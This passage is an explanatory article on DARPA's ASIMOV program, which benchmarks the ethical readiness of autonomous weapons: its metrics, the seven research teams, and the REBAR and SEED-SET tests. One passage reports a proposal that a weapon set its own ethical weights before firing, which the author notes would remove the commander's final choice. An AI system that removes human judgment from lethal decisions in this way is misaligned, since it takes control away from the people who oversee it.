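# DARPA's ASIMOV program: the seven research teams and the ethics advisory group

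## January 2024: what DARPA asked the teams to build

ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, is a US military research program that aims to find out whether anyone can measure the ethical performance of autonomous weapons with numbers. An autonomous weapon usually means one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This is only a working definition, because no one can agree on what the term means, as Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

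ASIMOV is a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which is part of the Department of War, called the Department of Defense when the program began. The United States created DARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The agency pays companies and universities to do research and calls them "performers". The program is named in honor of the writer Isaac Asimov, who introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942 and often wrote stories about cases where those laws failed.

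On January 25, 2024, DARPA solicited proposals in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). It wanted benchmarks to measure the ethical difficulty of a military scenario and the readiness of an autonomous system to act ethically in it. The benchmarks are meant for military testers, who evaluate equipment during development and again under operational conditions. DARPA would not pay for autonomous systems or the algorithms that run them. When it announced the seven research teams that December, DARPA (2024) repeated those limits and added that the program builds no weapons. The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

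The Strategic Technology Office, one of DARPA's six technical offices, issued the solicitation and appears to still run the program. The program's web page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, names no office, but the program manager's staff page, DARPA's *Timothy Klausutis*, lists him there. DARPA revised the solicitation on February 9, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA updates ASIMOV program*, and took proposals until March 28. The program was small by DARPA's standards, with a budget request of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million to follow in 2025, according to The New Republic.

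### From five principles to things a tester can record

DARPA took the Department of Defense's five principles for responsible AI from the department's June 2022 strategy. Under these principles, the department's AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA asked performers to break each principle down into key attributes, then break those down into values, actions and behaviors. The values, actions and behaviors then need observables, which are quantities that a tester can record and use as evidence. DARPA illustrated the first stages with one example per principle.

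| Principle | Key attribute | Example of a derived behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Exercising care | Operators and the system took the care that the situation called for |
| Equitable | Minimizing bias | Developers worked to limit unintended bias in building, testing and fielding the AI |
| Traceable | Transparent method | Developers used methods, data and documentation that an auditor can inspect |
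| Reliable | Testing for safety, security and effectiveness | Engineers provided a way to disengage or shut down a system that misbehaves |
| Governable | Fulfilling the intended function | Engineers designed the system to detect and avoid unintended consequences |

The examples for Equitable and Traceable describe how developers behave, which a simulated engagement would not reveal, so DARPA asked for observables at every stage from initial development and training to sustainment. The rows also overlap. The ability to shut down a misbehaving system could go under Governable as easily as under Reliable, and a performer that scores the two separately has to decide where to count that evidence.

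DARPA supplied a starter list of observables for the engagement itself. Some concern target sensing, such as search, detection and identification. Others concern context: weather, clutter, keep-out zones, and nearby people and property. The longest group covers engagement reasoning, including the rules of engagement, the collateral damage estimate, proportional force, and whether the weapon could have moved to another target. Software can compare coordinates with a keep-out zone, but the "ability to predict unintended consequence", also on the list, is closer to a research problem of its own.

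Commander's intent also appears there, and DARPA gave it special weight. It is a commander's statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, which subordinates follow when plans change. It is one of the "military operational values", DARPA's term for the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel's decisions and actions in operations. DARPA reported that its recent programs had performed better when their designers built such values in explicitly.

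The teams could add principles, and DARPA pointed them to the law on how wars may be fought and when states may resort to war. But it confined the benchmark to doctrine, international humanitarian law, rules of engagement and ethical standards "that can be enumerated". This restriction makes the job more tractable but leaves out anything nobody has managed to write down.

### Reference, Instance, Approach and the readiness levels

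DARPA borrowed its vocabulary from open systems architecture, a way of designing systems around shared interfaces, and explained it by analogy with the National Electrical Code, the US compilation of standards for safe wiring. The complete code corresponds to a complete set of standards for autonomy, which ASIMOV does not attempt. An electrician wiring a factory needs only the sections that apply to factories. Those sections correspond to the Reference, which in ASIMOV covers autonomous weapons. An Instance is a specific case to check against the Reference, such as a particular safety aspect of the factory, and an Approach is the specific procedure for handling it.

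In the military version, an Instance is a scenario, such as an aircraft seeking a target on the ground, and an Approach is the autonomy software under test. A tester can run several Approaches through the same Instance. The tester uses the Reference first to rate how ethically difficult the Instance is, then to rate how the Approach performs in it. Neither rating is very informative without the other, because software that makes no errors in an empty desert may have demonstrated less than software that makes occasional errors in a crowded town.

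DARPA based the scale on technology readiness levels, which NASA developed in the 1970s and engineers now widely use to state how mature a technology is. An Autonomy Readiness Level (ARL) would do the same for ethical performance. A system would have a level for each principle. DARPA's examples were "Responsible ARL5" and "Equitable ARL8".

DARPA did not expect a comprehensive set of ARLs from this program. It left each performer to decide how many levels there should be, what each one means, which observables it requires and how to score it. One performer's level 5 therefore need not match another's until the program adopts a common scale. Ethical performance also may not advance through successive levels as engineering maturity does. A component that works in flight has usually worked in a laboratory first, but a weapon might respect every no-strike list and still use disproportionate force.

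### Why lethal weapons

DARPA chose lethal autonomous weapons because it considered them the most demanding test of an ethical benchmark. It argued that developers of self-driving cars and language models have plentiful training data and relatively controlled surroundings, while a weapon has to operate with limited information in a hostile and changing environment. A weapon also has to conform to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which DARPA described as leaving "no room for error". Because chains of automated decisions were growing longer and faster, DARPA wanted a benchmark that could judge each decision up to and including the decision to engage.

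This is a good argument for using weapons as a stress test, but it gives less support to DARPA's hope that the method will also serve civilian autonomy, because a benchmark made from no-strike lists and rules of engagement may be of little use to a carmaker. The policy is also under strain. In May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", The Cipher Brief reported.

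### The simulator, the test ports and an ethical confusion matrix

Each team had to build a generative environment, meaning simulation software that produces many variants of a scenario. DARPA specified commercial physics engines that can render a scene as infrared cameras, laser sensors and radar would register it. Testers would connect the algorithms under test to the software, explore "what if?" questions, and collect enough runs for statistics. The scenarios were supposed to get harder with each iteration. DARPA suggested changes such as larger forces, reduced communications bandwidth, altered rules of engagement and enemy deception. For the second phase it added perfidy, the war crime of feigning a protected status, such as surrender, to attack.

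DARPA conceded that synthetic scenes lack much of what real sensors pick up. It answered that ASIMOV is about how a weapon reasons over an engagement, and that how well the weapon detects objects is a separate question.

The same division explains the test ports, the points where a tester can read a system's internal information as well as its final decision. A weapon that holds its fire near a school may have recognized the school and applied a rule, or it may have failed to detect its target. The output is the same either way, so a tester needs to see the intermediate steps to know which happened. DARPA therefore wanted algorithms that are "white box" or at least "gray box", meaning wholly or partly open to inspection, and it told performers to begin with open-source or similarly transparent ones. A manufacturer with a closed system would have to make it partly open to inspection before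 anyone could score it properly.

DARPA also suggested an ethical counterpart to the confusion matrix, a table engineers use to score a classifier. For software that identifies tanks, a true positive is a tank it labels a tank, and a false positive is something else it labels a tank. A false negative is a tank it misses, and a true negative is another object it correctly does not label a tank. DARPA believed that similar methods "may one day be used" to sort ethical successes and failures, and to study the reasoning behind each and its repercussions. It did not define the four ethical categories. One natural reading is that "engage" is the positive result, so an ethical false positive is an attack the weapon should not have made, and a false negative is a justified attack it did not make.

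The second matrix is meant to judge ethical performance independently of technical performance, and the two can differ. A weapon may identify an enemy vehicle correctly and fire with no regard for bystanders. The reverse case is less clear. If the software mistakes an ambulance for a military truck and then applies every rule properly to the truck, it has made an obvious technical error, but its reasoning was sound given the input. However, how much certainty to demand before firing is itself an ethical choice, and DARPA's own list places the accuracy of target identification under engagement reasoning.

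### Two phases and three metrics

The plan covered 24 months in two equal phases, the second at DARPA's option. In Phase I, the teams would break down the principles, build a first Reference and a simulator, and test them on scenarios they had mostly chosen themselves. A design review was due within six months and results within eleven. DARPA would then set thresholds for the lower ARLs and select material for a program-wide Reference, and it might drop some teams or narrow their work. Phase II would add harder scenarios, thresholds for the higher ARLs, and possibly field data to check the simulator against real sensors. Government evaluators, a technical community panel and an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications would follow the work throughout.

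In its January solicitation, DARPA warned performers to expect to need its permission to publish. By December 2024, it was promising that the work would be public.

DARPA chose three metrics for judging the benchmarks themselves, with the results to inform its decisions on continued funding.

| Metric | What it measures | Phase I target | Phase II target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of cases that the Reference can measure | 80% | 95% |
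| Repeatability | Share of trials that return the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far a performer can cut the inputs without losing effectiveness | None | Not set |

Coverage is the simplest. If a tester runs 1,000 randomly varied Instances and the Reference accurately measures 800 of them, Coverage is 800/1,000, or 80%. DARPA explained "accurately" as "correctly, or without outputting an error", but these are different standards. A program that assigns level 4 to every scenario never outputs an error, even when level 4 is wrong. The percentage also depends on which scenarios are tested, and in Phase I they come from the performer's own simulator. As a safeguard, government evaluators would decide whether the coverage was acceptable by checking it against a list of conditions from the user community. DARPA expected the list to have more than 100 conditions.

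Repeatability has a more serious ambiguity. The Reference returns a level for each principle, and DARPA's formula divides the number of times it returns the *correct* level by the number of trials. The worked example instead counts how often it returns the *same* scores. A tester runs 50 similar Instances with minor variations, such as a missing test port or a switch from infrared to radar, and 30 return the same scores, so Repeatability is 30/50, or 60%. If the correct level were 3 and the Reference returned 5 in all 50 runs, Repeatability would be 100% by the example's method but zero by the formula.

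Under the formula, if there are five levels and their errors are independent, each level has to be correct about 92.6% of the time for the whole set to reach 68%, and about 99% of the time for it to reach 95%. Fifty runs are also too few to measure the score precisely. A result of 60% from 50 independent trials has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way, so a Reference that truly meets the 68% target could easily produce it. Some small changes to a scenario should also change the score. Using a different sensor should not affect the ethics of a scenario, but moving a civilian a few meters, into the blast radius, should affect both the ethics and the score.

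DARPA's example for Compactness is a Reference with 100 inputs that still works after the performer cuts them to 40, which gives 100/40, or 2.5. DARPA set no target, leaving that to later discussion with performers and testers. The definition and the example also differ here. The definition requires 90% of the Coverage achieved in Phase I, which would be 72% of cases for a Reference that had only just met its target, while the example requires 90% Coverage outright. Both are below the 95% that DARPA set for Coverage in Phase II.

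The gap matters most for rare events. An observable that detects perfidy would affect few scenarios, so a performer could delete it with little reduction in Coverage and lose some of the cases in which a mistake would be most serious. DARPA did ask for an "impact factor" for each observable, which might prevent that deletion if the calculation reflects severity as well as frequency.

A correct level also requires an agreed ethical answer. DARPA listed "ground truth" among the components of each performer's proposal, so the performer supplies both the test and its correct answers, subject to outside review. This is tolerable for some observables, since reviewers will seldom dispute whether a weapon fired into a keep-out zone. They may well dispute whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate to the military gain, and experienced officers can reach different conclusions from the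 same facts. On such questions, a high Repeatability score would show only that the benchmark applies somebody's judgment consistently. Rebecca Crootof, a University of Richmond professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, described a more modest aim to The New Republic. She said it would be worth having a firmer answer, yes or no, on whether a computer can capture ethics, and did not claim that DARPA thinks it can.

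## Late 2024 to 2025: the seven teams and their plans

On December 19, 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. It gave no details of the individual plans beyond "multiple theoretical frameworks, as well as quantifiability and safety and assurance". CoVar, Kitware, Saab and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) each published its own announcement. Lockheed Martin's team described its method in a paper, and a scientist at RTX discussed hers in an interview.

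| Team | Partners | Project name | Contract value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVar | Duality AI | GEARS | $8 million |
| Kitware | Duality AI, Charles River Analytics, University of Pennsylvania, Shadowbox, David Barnes LLC, Veraitech | Not found | $3.9 million |
| Lockheed Martin | Researchers at Georgia Tech and Penn State | Not found | Not found |
| RTX Technology Research Center | Not found | Not found | Not found |
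| Saab | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | RESPECT | Not found |
| Systems & Technology Research | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| UNSW | Arizona State University | Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems | Not found |

Kitware (2024) published the value of its own contract. The value of CoVar's comes from Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, which reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory awarded the contract on DARPA's behalf. The two contracts total $11.9 million, or 44% of the $27 million DARPA requested for 2024 and 2025. CoVar's contract is worth about twice as much as Kitware's, but the two may not cover the same work because it is unclear whether either value includes the optional second phase.

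The $27 million figure comes from The New Republic. HigherGov's *Network-Centric Warfare Technology*, the budget summary that comes closest to covering ASIMOV, does not confirm it because it lists no separate figure for the program. It covers a whole DARPA budget line, which includes benchmarks for the "ethical readiness of autonomous military systems" that are almost certainly ASIMOV. The line came to $922 million in 2024 and $867 million in 2025, so ASIMOV's $22 million request for 2025 would be about 2.5% of that year's total. DARPA moved the line's work to a different budget line starting in fiscal 2026.

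The New Republic also reported that DARPA had split the money into small, partial awards, and suggested that the agency's leaders might think the research is a dead end. The split is weak evidence of pessimism, because DARPA had said in its solicitation that it expected to make multiple awards.

### CoVar's graphs and a shared simulator

CoVar, an AI company in Virginia, is building a testing system named GEARS, short for Gauging Ethical Autonomous Reliable Systems. CoVar (2024) planned to represent each scenario, and the commander's intent, as a knowledge graph, a network in which points stand for things and links for the relationships between them. The scenario graph might link an enemy convoy to a hospital 200 meters away, while the intent graph links the convoy to "destroy" and the hospital to "protect". People and software can both read such graphs, and CoVar intends to use them to derive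 an "ethical challenge rating", its version of DARPA's ethical difficulty.

CoVar has not explained the calculation, and no later paper on GEARS seems to have appeared. One plausible method is to look for conflicts between the graphs, such as a hospital inside the blast radius of the only weapon that could destroy the convoy, and to raise the rating for each one. Somebody would still have to decide how much each conflict counts, and most of the ethical judgment would go into that decision. A graph is only a notation, although Pete Torrione, CoVar's chief technology officer, has described GEARS as "a new mathematics of ethics".

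The graphs can also serve as input to Falcon, Duality AI's simulator, which generates the corresponding scenes (Duality AI, 2025). Falcon simulates the kinds of sensors that DARPA specified, feeds their output to the autonomy software under test, and records data for comparing the software's actions with the true state of the scene. A tester could therefore change one link in a graph and get both a new scene and a new rating. But anything the graph's author forgot, such as an ambulance, would be missing from both.

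Duality AI also belongs to Kitware's team, which planned to test systems in hundreds of synthetic scenarios and later published its benchmark in *REBAR* (2026). The two teams are competitors, since DARPA could drop either after the first phase. Sharing a supplier might make it easier to run one team's scenarios through the other's benchmark. But if both teams use Falcon, agreement between their results would be less convincing, because a flaw in how it simulates smoke or crowds could affect both sets of scores in the same way.

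### Lockheed Martin's ethics knowledge graph

Lockheed Martin's team also uses a knowledge graph, but its graph represents an argument about the weapon. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Ronald Arkin, Alan Wagner and two Lockheed Martin employees, describes the method. Arkin is a roboticist at Georgia Tech who published a book on governing lethal robots in 2009, and Wagner is at Penn State. The paper is undated, but its DARPA contract number contains the digits for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, so the team probably finished the paper after that.

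The top claim in the graph is that the weapon acts ethically. No test can prove this directly, so the team splits it into five claims, one for each of the Defense Department's principles, and keeps splitting those until it reaches claims that observables can prove. One branch might run from "the weapon is responsible" to "it takes care near protected buildings" to "it released no munition with a hospital inside the blast radius", which a tester can check against a log. The structure comes from assurance cases, which engineers use to argue that a system such as an aircraft is safe.

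Observables can show whether the claims at the bottom of the graph are true, but not whether those claims are enough to establish the one at the top. For example, if the graph has no claim about surrendering soldiers, a weapon could satisfy every claim in it and still fire on them. The team labeled its example graph "under development", so its coverage may have improved since.

For the legal content, Arkin and colleagues begin with four principles of the law of war:

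- Military necessity requires that the use of force bring a military advantage.
- Humanity rules out inhumane weapons and inhumane treatment of civilians.
- Distinction requires telling combatants from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered.
- Proportionality, as the team defines it, rules out more force than the military objective requires.

The rules of engagement then add limits for the particular mission. The team suggests writing all of this in deontic logic, a formal language for stating what an agent must, may and must not do.

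The team's definition of proportionality differs from the usual test in the law of armed conflict, which compares the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage. An attack could use the least force that will destroy its target and still fail that test, because even the smallest adequate bomb might kill dozens of people nearby. If the graph encodes the team's definition literally, a weapon could meet the graph's proportionality requirement but fail the legal test in the cases where the principle matters most.

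The team's version of the ARL has two parts for each principle. The first is a whole number for legal compliance. A 0 means that the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, and a 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum. The second part is optional and consists of letters for ethical capabilities beyond what the law requires:

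| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Double intention: the attacker deliberately reduces harm to civilians and accepts the cost of doing so |
| B | Honor: the weapon supports honorable conduct |
| C | *Jus ad bellum*: assurance about whether the war itself is just |
| D | Context reasoning: the weapon helps a soldier with difficult choices |

A weapon might thus score "Responsible 3A". Keeping the letters separate has the advantage that no amount of honor can turn a 0 into a 1. However, it leaves the scores without a complete order, since the scheme does not determine whether a 2AB is better than a 4. The numbers also need a unit, which the team does not specify. A 20% improvement on legality could mean 20% fewer civilian deaths, 20% fewer violations or something else.

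Some of the letters fit poorly. C concerns the decision to go to war, which governments make, so it hardly seems to be a property of a drone. No letter represents the long-term effects of an attack on the "hearts and minds" of a population, although the paper discusses them as one of its four main ethical concerns. D is easier to justify. The paper's example is a child soldier who is openly attacking. The law may permit a soldier to shoot the child in self-defense even if another course of action is available.

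### A convoy, a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi

The team illustrates its testing plan with a case from Arkin's 2009 book. An armed drone is flying a set route and is authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside kill zones that planners have marked. In the second zone, it identifies an enemy convoy. A hospital is just to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north, and a lone taxi is parked directly to the south. The drone's controller then tries to attack.

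The paper ends its discussion of the case there and refers readers to the book for the rest. A convoy is a permitted type of target, this one is inside a kill zone, and the drone has distinguished it from its surroundings, so a weapon that made only these first, easy checks would fire.

The surroundings are the harder part. Suppose one drone drops a large bomb that also destroys part of the hospital. If a lawyer judged that attack illegal, it would score 0. A second drone uses a small missile that destroys the convoy and kills the taxi driver, which might be lawful and earn a 1. A third shifts its aim to the east, the only side with nothing listed on it, or follows the convoy until it has passed the hospital. The third drone risks losing its target if the convoy leaves the kill zone. Double intention requires accepting such a risk to protect civilians, so this drone might earn a higher number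 and an A. These scores are illustrative, as the team published none for this case.

To produce actual scores, the team would combine three components:

| Component | What the team scores | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical Difficulty | The use case, here the convoy and its surroundings | Before simulation |
| Ethical Capability | The weapon, from its capabilities, design and testing records | Before simulation |
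| Ethical Activity | What the weapon does in the simulated mission | During simulation |

For the convoy, Difficulty would presumably reflect the three nearby sites, and Capability would reflect whether the drone can recognize a hospital or choose a smaller warhead. Activity would come from many simulated variants of the mission. The observables recorded through the test ports become evidence for the lowest claims in the graph.

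The Difficulty score stays the same across trials, which is a problem when some trials are harder than others. A variant with an empty apartment building is much easier than one with 200 people inside, and a drone that fires in both behaves worse in the second. The team could avoid this by treating the two variants as separate use cases, but it would then have many more use cases to score.

Arkin and colleagues report no test results and give no formula for combining the three components. The choice of formula could change the result a lot. Suppose a weapon is capable of sparing the hospital but bombs it anyway, and scores 4 out of 5 for the difficulty of its scenario, 5 for capability and 1 for behavior. Averaging the scores gives 3.3, which seems respectable, while taking the lowest gives 1. The weapon should not get much credit for a capability it did not use.

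### UNSW and the problem of weights

The most detailed work to come from UNSW is about combining ethical scores. Deane-Peter Baker, a professor in the humanities school at UNSW Canberra, leads the team, which includes engineers, lawyers and psychologists. In UNSW's announcement, Baker complained that international discussion of autonomous weapons had stayed "at a level of generality", and said he wanted to evaluate the readiness of particular systems. Neither that announcement nor ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* explains what "adversarial generative" ethics means.

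The most likely explanation comes from three researchers in UNSW Canberra's computing school, which is part of the project. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) discusses computational red teaming, in which software plays the opponent. The software simulates a scenario, scores how the system under test behaved, and uses the score to generate harder scenarios, concentrating on those where something is likely to go badly wrong. The paper does not use the phrase "adversarial generative" or mention ASIMOV. It acknowledges Defense Department funding that reached UNSW through a subcontract, so the link to ASIMOV is probable but unconfirmed.

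Such a search needs a single score to follow, and it runs too many scenarios for a person to weigh the ethics of each. Akay and colleagues therefore have people approve the ethical measures before the simulation and a commander choose among a few options after it. Software sets the weights in between. The researchers assume that somebody has already found acceptable measures for things like proportionality. That is a large assumption, because finding such measures is most of what DARPA is paying the teams to do.

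Their example has two attributes. Force protection approximates the military advantage of attacking, and proportionality approximates how far ethics permits the attack. To represent a weapon in two scenarios, they drew 1,200 samples from a statistical distribution in place of a simulator. The weapon averaged 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality in Scenario 1, and 8 and 10 in Scenario 2. A higher combined score means the scenario is more favorable for using the weapon.

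All three of their weighting methods start from variance, or how widely an attribute's scores spread. Force protection had a variance of 7.0 in Scenario 1 and 2.5 in Scenario 2, so the two scenarios' shares of its total variance were 74% and 26%. The shares for proportionality were 20% and 80%. The first method weights each attribute by the entropy of its shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. The second gives more weight to the attribute whose shares differ more from an expert's prior expectations. The third compares each attribute's entropy with that of the others.

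| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 score | Scenario 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison of entropies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The ranking depends on the method. Scenario 1 comes first whenever force protection gets more than about 46% of the weight, and Scenario 2 does otherwise. The researchers take the reversal as a reason to include human judgment. A weighted sum can also hide an ethical problem. Under two of the methods, the weapon looks better suited to the scenario where it scored 4 for proportionality than to the one where it scored 10, because a high military benefit outweighed the low score. Lockheed Martin gives illegal uses a 0 to prevent that kind of trade-off.

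The weighting methods have problems. The researchers argue that an attribute deserves less weight if its variance is similar across the alternatives, but the first method gives it more, because entropy is highest in that case. The second method gives no weight to an attribute whose variation the expert predicted perfectly, however important that attribute is. The third method's formula always produces the same value for both attributes when there are only two, so the weights in the example had to be equal.

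Akay and colleagues add that an autonomous weapon could use their approach on its own, running simulations and setting its own weights before deciding whether to fire. That would go beyond ASIMOV, which excludes algorithms for autonomous systems. It would also remove the commander's final choice, one of the two places where their testing method keeps human judgment.

### RTX, Saab, and Systems & Technology Research

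Much less is public about the work at RTX, the arms maker formerly known as Raytheon. Peggy Wu, a research scientist there, told The New Republic that a machine takes a first step toward introspection when it recognizes that it could have done something else, and that it can then ask whether it should. "The idea of doubt for us is really more like probability," Wu said, and added that the computation "explodes" quickly. A weapon with five options at each of ten successive decisions has 5^10, or almost 10 million, possible sequences.

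Wu was describing how a machine might reason and did not explain how RTX would turn this into a benchmark. A tester could read the probabilities through a test port. A weapon acts the same way whether it rates firing above not firing by 51% to 49% or by 99% to 1%, but a tester would want to know if the decision was that close. The tester would also have to work out whether the number reflects uncertainty about a fact, such as whether a truck is military, or about whether firing is right even if it is. A weapon can also assign 99% to a wrong answer. To find out whether the probabilities are reliable, a tester would have to check whether judgments rated at 90% are correct about 90% of the time, which again requires agreed answers to the ethical questions.

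Saab and MIT named their project RESPECT, for Responsible Ethical Standards for Pioneering Effective Combat Technologies, and planned to use a language model to generate increasingly difficult variations of a scenario. No public account of Systems & Technology Research's work seems to exist beyond the company's name in DARPA's announcement.

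## 2026: the tests published by Kitware and Saab–MIT

Two of the seven teams published working tests in 2026. Researchers at MIT and Saab released SEED-SET in March, and Kitware's team followed with REBAR in May. Both papers acknowledge DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but their authors and subject matter tie them to the program. Devesh Upadhyay of Saab and Chuchu Fan of MIT, who co-wrote SEED-SET, are among the leaders of the RESPECT team that Saab announced. REBAR lists author affiliations that match partners Kitware named for its ASIMOV contract, and the test produces an ARL.

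### How REBAR turns a scenario into a score

REBAR stands for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness. Kitware's team broke the Defense Department's five principles down into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviors and 135 observables. One attribute, for example, is that a drone refrains from marking targets near bystanders. If every behavior has at least one observable of its own, then at least 107 of the 121 have only one. If the simulator recorded that observable incorrectly, the tester would have no other observable of the same behavior to check it against.

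A test starts with a written scenario. A language model, combined with explicit rules, calculates the scenario's ethical difficulty and explains the result. Language models also help generate many variants, each a list of settings such as the weather or the density of civilians. Duality AI's simulator, Falcon, then runs the variants with the autonomy software controlling the drone. Custom programs search the simulation's logs for the observables, and REBAR converts the results into a score for each attribute.

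Each setting in a test has a difficulty rating, and the lowest of these becomes the rating for the whole test. In one of Kitware's examples, a drone flies five hours before solar noon with a rain level of 1 and a fog level of 2. The rain has the lowest rating, 20, so the test is rated 20. If the rain level is 2 and the fog level is 1, the fog has the lowest rating and the test is again rated 20. This method scores passes cautiously, because one hard setting cannot give a drone a high score when another was easy. It scores failures less fairly, because a failure in thick fog and light rain counts as a failure at 20 even if the fog made the test very hard.

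REBAR then combines the runs. In Kitware's worked example, one run scores 30 and another scores 50, which gives an average ARL of 40 at 83% confidence. The paper's formula for confidence counts whole runs, which could give only 0%, 50% or 100% here. The 83% in the example's table presumably comes from counting smaller units, and five passed checks out of six would produce it. If a drone failed one check out of 20 in every run, its confidence would be 95% when counting checks but zero when counting only runs without a failure.

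Oddly, failing an easy item raises the score. If a drone passes three items with difficulties of 20, 40 and 60, its score is their average, 40. If it fails the easiest one, the other two average 50, so the score rises by 10 while the confidence drops from 100% to 67%. The score is meant to describe how hard the passed items were, and the confidence how consistently the drone passes, so readers need both. But DARPA planned to set performance thresholds for each ARL, and a threshold on the score alone would favor a drone that failed the easy item over one that passed all three. Requiring a minimum confidence as well would fix most of this problem.

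### A drone that finds its targets and ignores bystanders

Kitware's team tried REBAR on one simulated drone. The drone receives an approximate target location from an intelligence report, flies to that area, and searches it in parallel strips. It engages a target only after its vision system has detected the object with enough confidence, seen it from several viewpoints, and given it the same label in consecutive frames. In one demonstration, the team changed only the targets' order of priority, and the drone took a different route. A tester can therefore observe how the drone responds to a commander's priorities.

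For the main experiment, the team generated 215 configurations, which had 12 distinct levels of ethical difficulty. The settings included the direction of approach, how well concealed things were, how many civilians were present and how close they were. The values listed for those four settings allow only 72 combinations, so something else must have varied too. The team scored five of the 43 attributes:

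| Attribute | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifying civilian people and vehicles | Good |
| Classifying enemy people and vehicles | Good |
| Detecting objects in general | Good |
| Accomplishing the mission | High success rate |
| Not marking targets near bystanders | Low confidence, even at low difficulty |

Kitware's team concluded that nobody should deploy this drone where civilians are likely to be present. That seems right, though the results "even at low difficulty" are weaker evidence than they appear. REBAR uses the lowest rating among the settings, so one easy setting can make a configuration low-difficulty even when civilians are close to the target.

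The drone's failure is also unsurprising. The conditions Kitware describes for engaging a target cover only whether the drone has identified it correctly, not who is standing nearby. If the software had no rule about bystanders, REBAR detected a defect that anyone could have found by reading the design. This is still a useful check, since a benchmark that missed such an obvious defect would be worthless. A harder trial would use a drone that has a rule about bystanders but applies it badly in some situations.

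Rain, fog and altitude determine how well a drone can see, which arguably has little to do with ethics. DARPA wanted ASIMOV to measure how weapons reason about an engagement, but a drone with a better camera would score higher on these settings without reasoning any better. REBAR partly addresses this by letting a tester replace the vision system with perfect detections. If the drone still marks targets near bystanders when it has correct information about where everyone is, poor vision cannot be the reason. The published result already suggests that the drone's main problem was how it used the information, since it was good at recognizing civilians and marked targets near them anyway.

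The objection still partly applies to the difficulty ratings. Fog makes it harder to find a target, but it does not by itself create a conflict between the mission and the safety of civilians. A convoy next to a hospital on a clear day seems ethically harder than an empty desert in fog, but a rating that depends mostly on weather could rank the desert as harder. The best way to settle this would be to ask military officers and lawyers to rate the same scenarios and compare their ratings with REBAR's. The drone results include no such comparison, and no figures for DARPA's program metrics (Coverage, Repeatability and Compactness).

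Kitware's team acknowledges other limits. People who understand both robotics and the military setting have to do a lot of work to break down the principles and write the programs that read the logs, and part of that work has to be repeated for each new domain. A simulation also cannot measure whether a physical kill switch works or whether the hardware can withstand tampering. Being unable to test the kill switch is a problem because DARPA's own example of reliability was the ability to shut a system down.

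### SEED-SET's two linked models

Kitware's team drew its configurations from a fixed list of settings. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses how to choose the next test when each one takes a lot of resources and there are too many possibilities to try them all. One of its power-grid scenarios has 40 variables. Twenty of these are yes-or-no choices, which alone allow 2^20, or about a million, combinations.

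SEED-SET uses two statistical models in sequence. The first predicts measured outcomes from a scenario, such as how much a grid design would cost. The second predicts how much a stakeholder would like those outcomes. Both are Gaussian processes, which estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty is usually small near scenarios the researchers have already tested and large elsewhere, so it indicates where another test would be informative.

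Measured outcomes come from a simulator, but no instrument can measure a preference. SEED-SET therefore asks a judge to compare two sets of outcomes and pick one, and infers a hidden preference score from many such choices. If the scores of the two options are h₁ and h₂, the model assumes that the judge picks the first with probability

Φ((h₁ − h₂) / (√2 λ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ represents how noisy the judge's choices are. Two equally good options give 50%. If the first is better by √2 λ, the judge picks it about 84% of the time.

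To choose the next pair of scenarios, SEED-SET looks for the highest total of three quantities:

- how much the test would reduce uncertainty about outcomes
- how much it would reduce uncertainty about the stakeholder's preferences
- how strongly the stakeholder is likely to prefer the scenario, given what the models have learned so far

The first two quantities encourage exploration, and the third concentrates the search on scenarios that matter to the stakeholder. After each test, the researchers update both models and repeat the process. The rule adds the three quantities without weights, although the first two measure information and the third is a preference score with no natural unit. The scale of the preference scores is therefore arbitrary, yet doubling it would shift the balance from exploring toward exploiting.

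### Power grids, fires and traffic

Parashar and colleagues tested SEED-SET on civilian problems and published no weapons scenario. Their two main studies concern a power grid and a firefighting drone, and a smaller one concerns traffic. In all three, they used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in place of the human judge.

| Study | What the scenario varies | Measured outcomes | What GPT-4o had to prefer |
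|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Where to install local energy sources, and their power limits | Evenness of voltage, cost, service to underserved areas, resilience | Better service to underserved areas, then lower cost |
| Fire rescue | Positions of buildings, a gas station and trees | Chemical damage from retardant, fire damage, risk of spread | More chemical damage and a higher risk of spread |
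| Traffic routing | Start and destination | Exposure of pedestrians and schools to traffic, route length | More exposure and longer routes |

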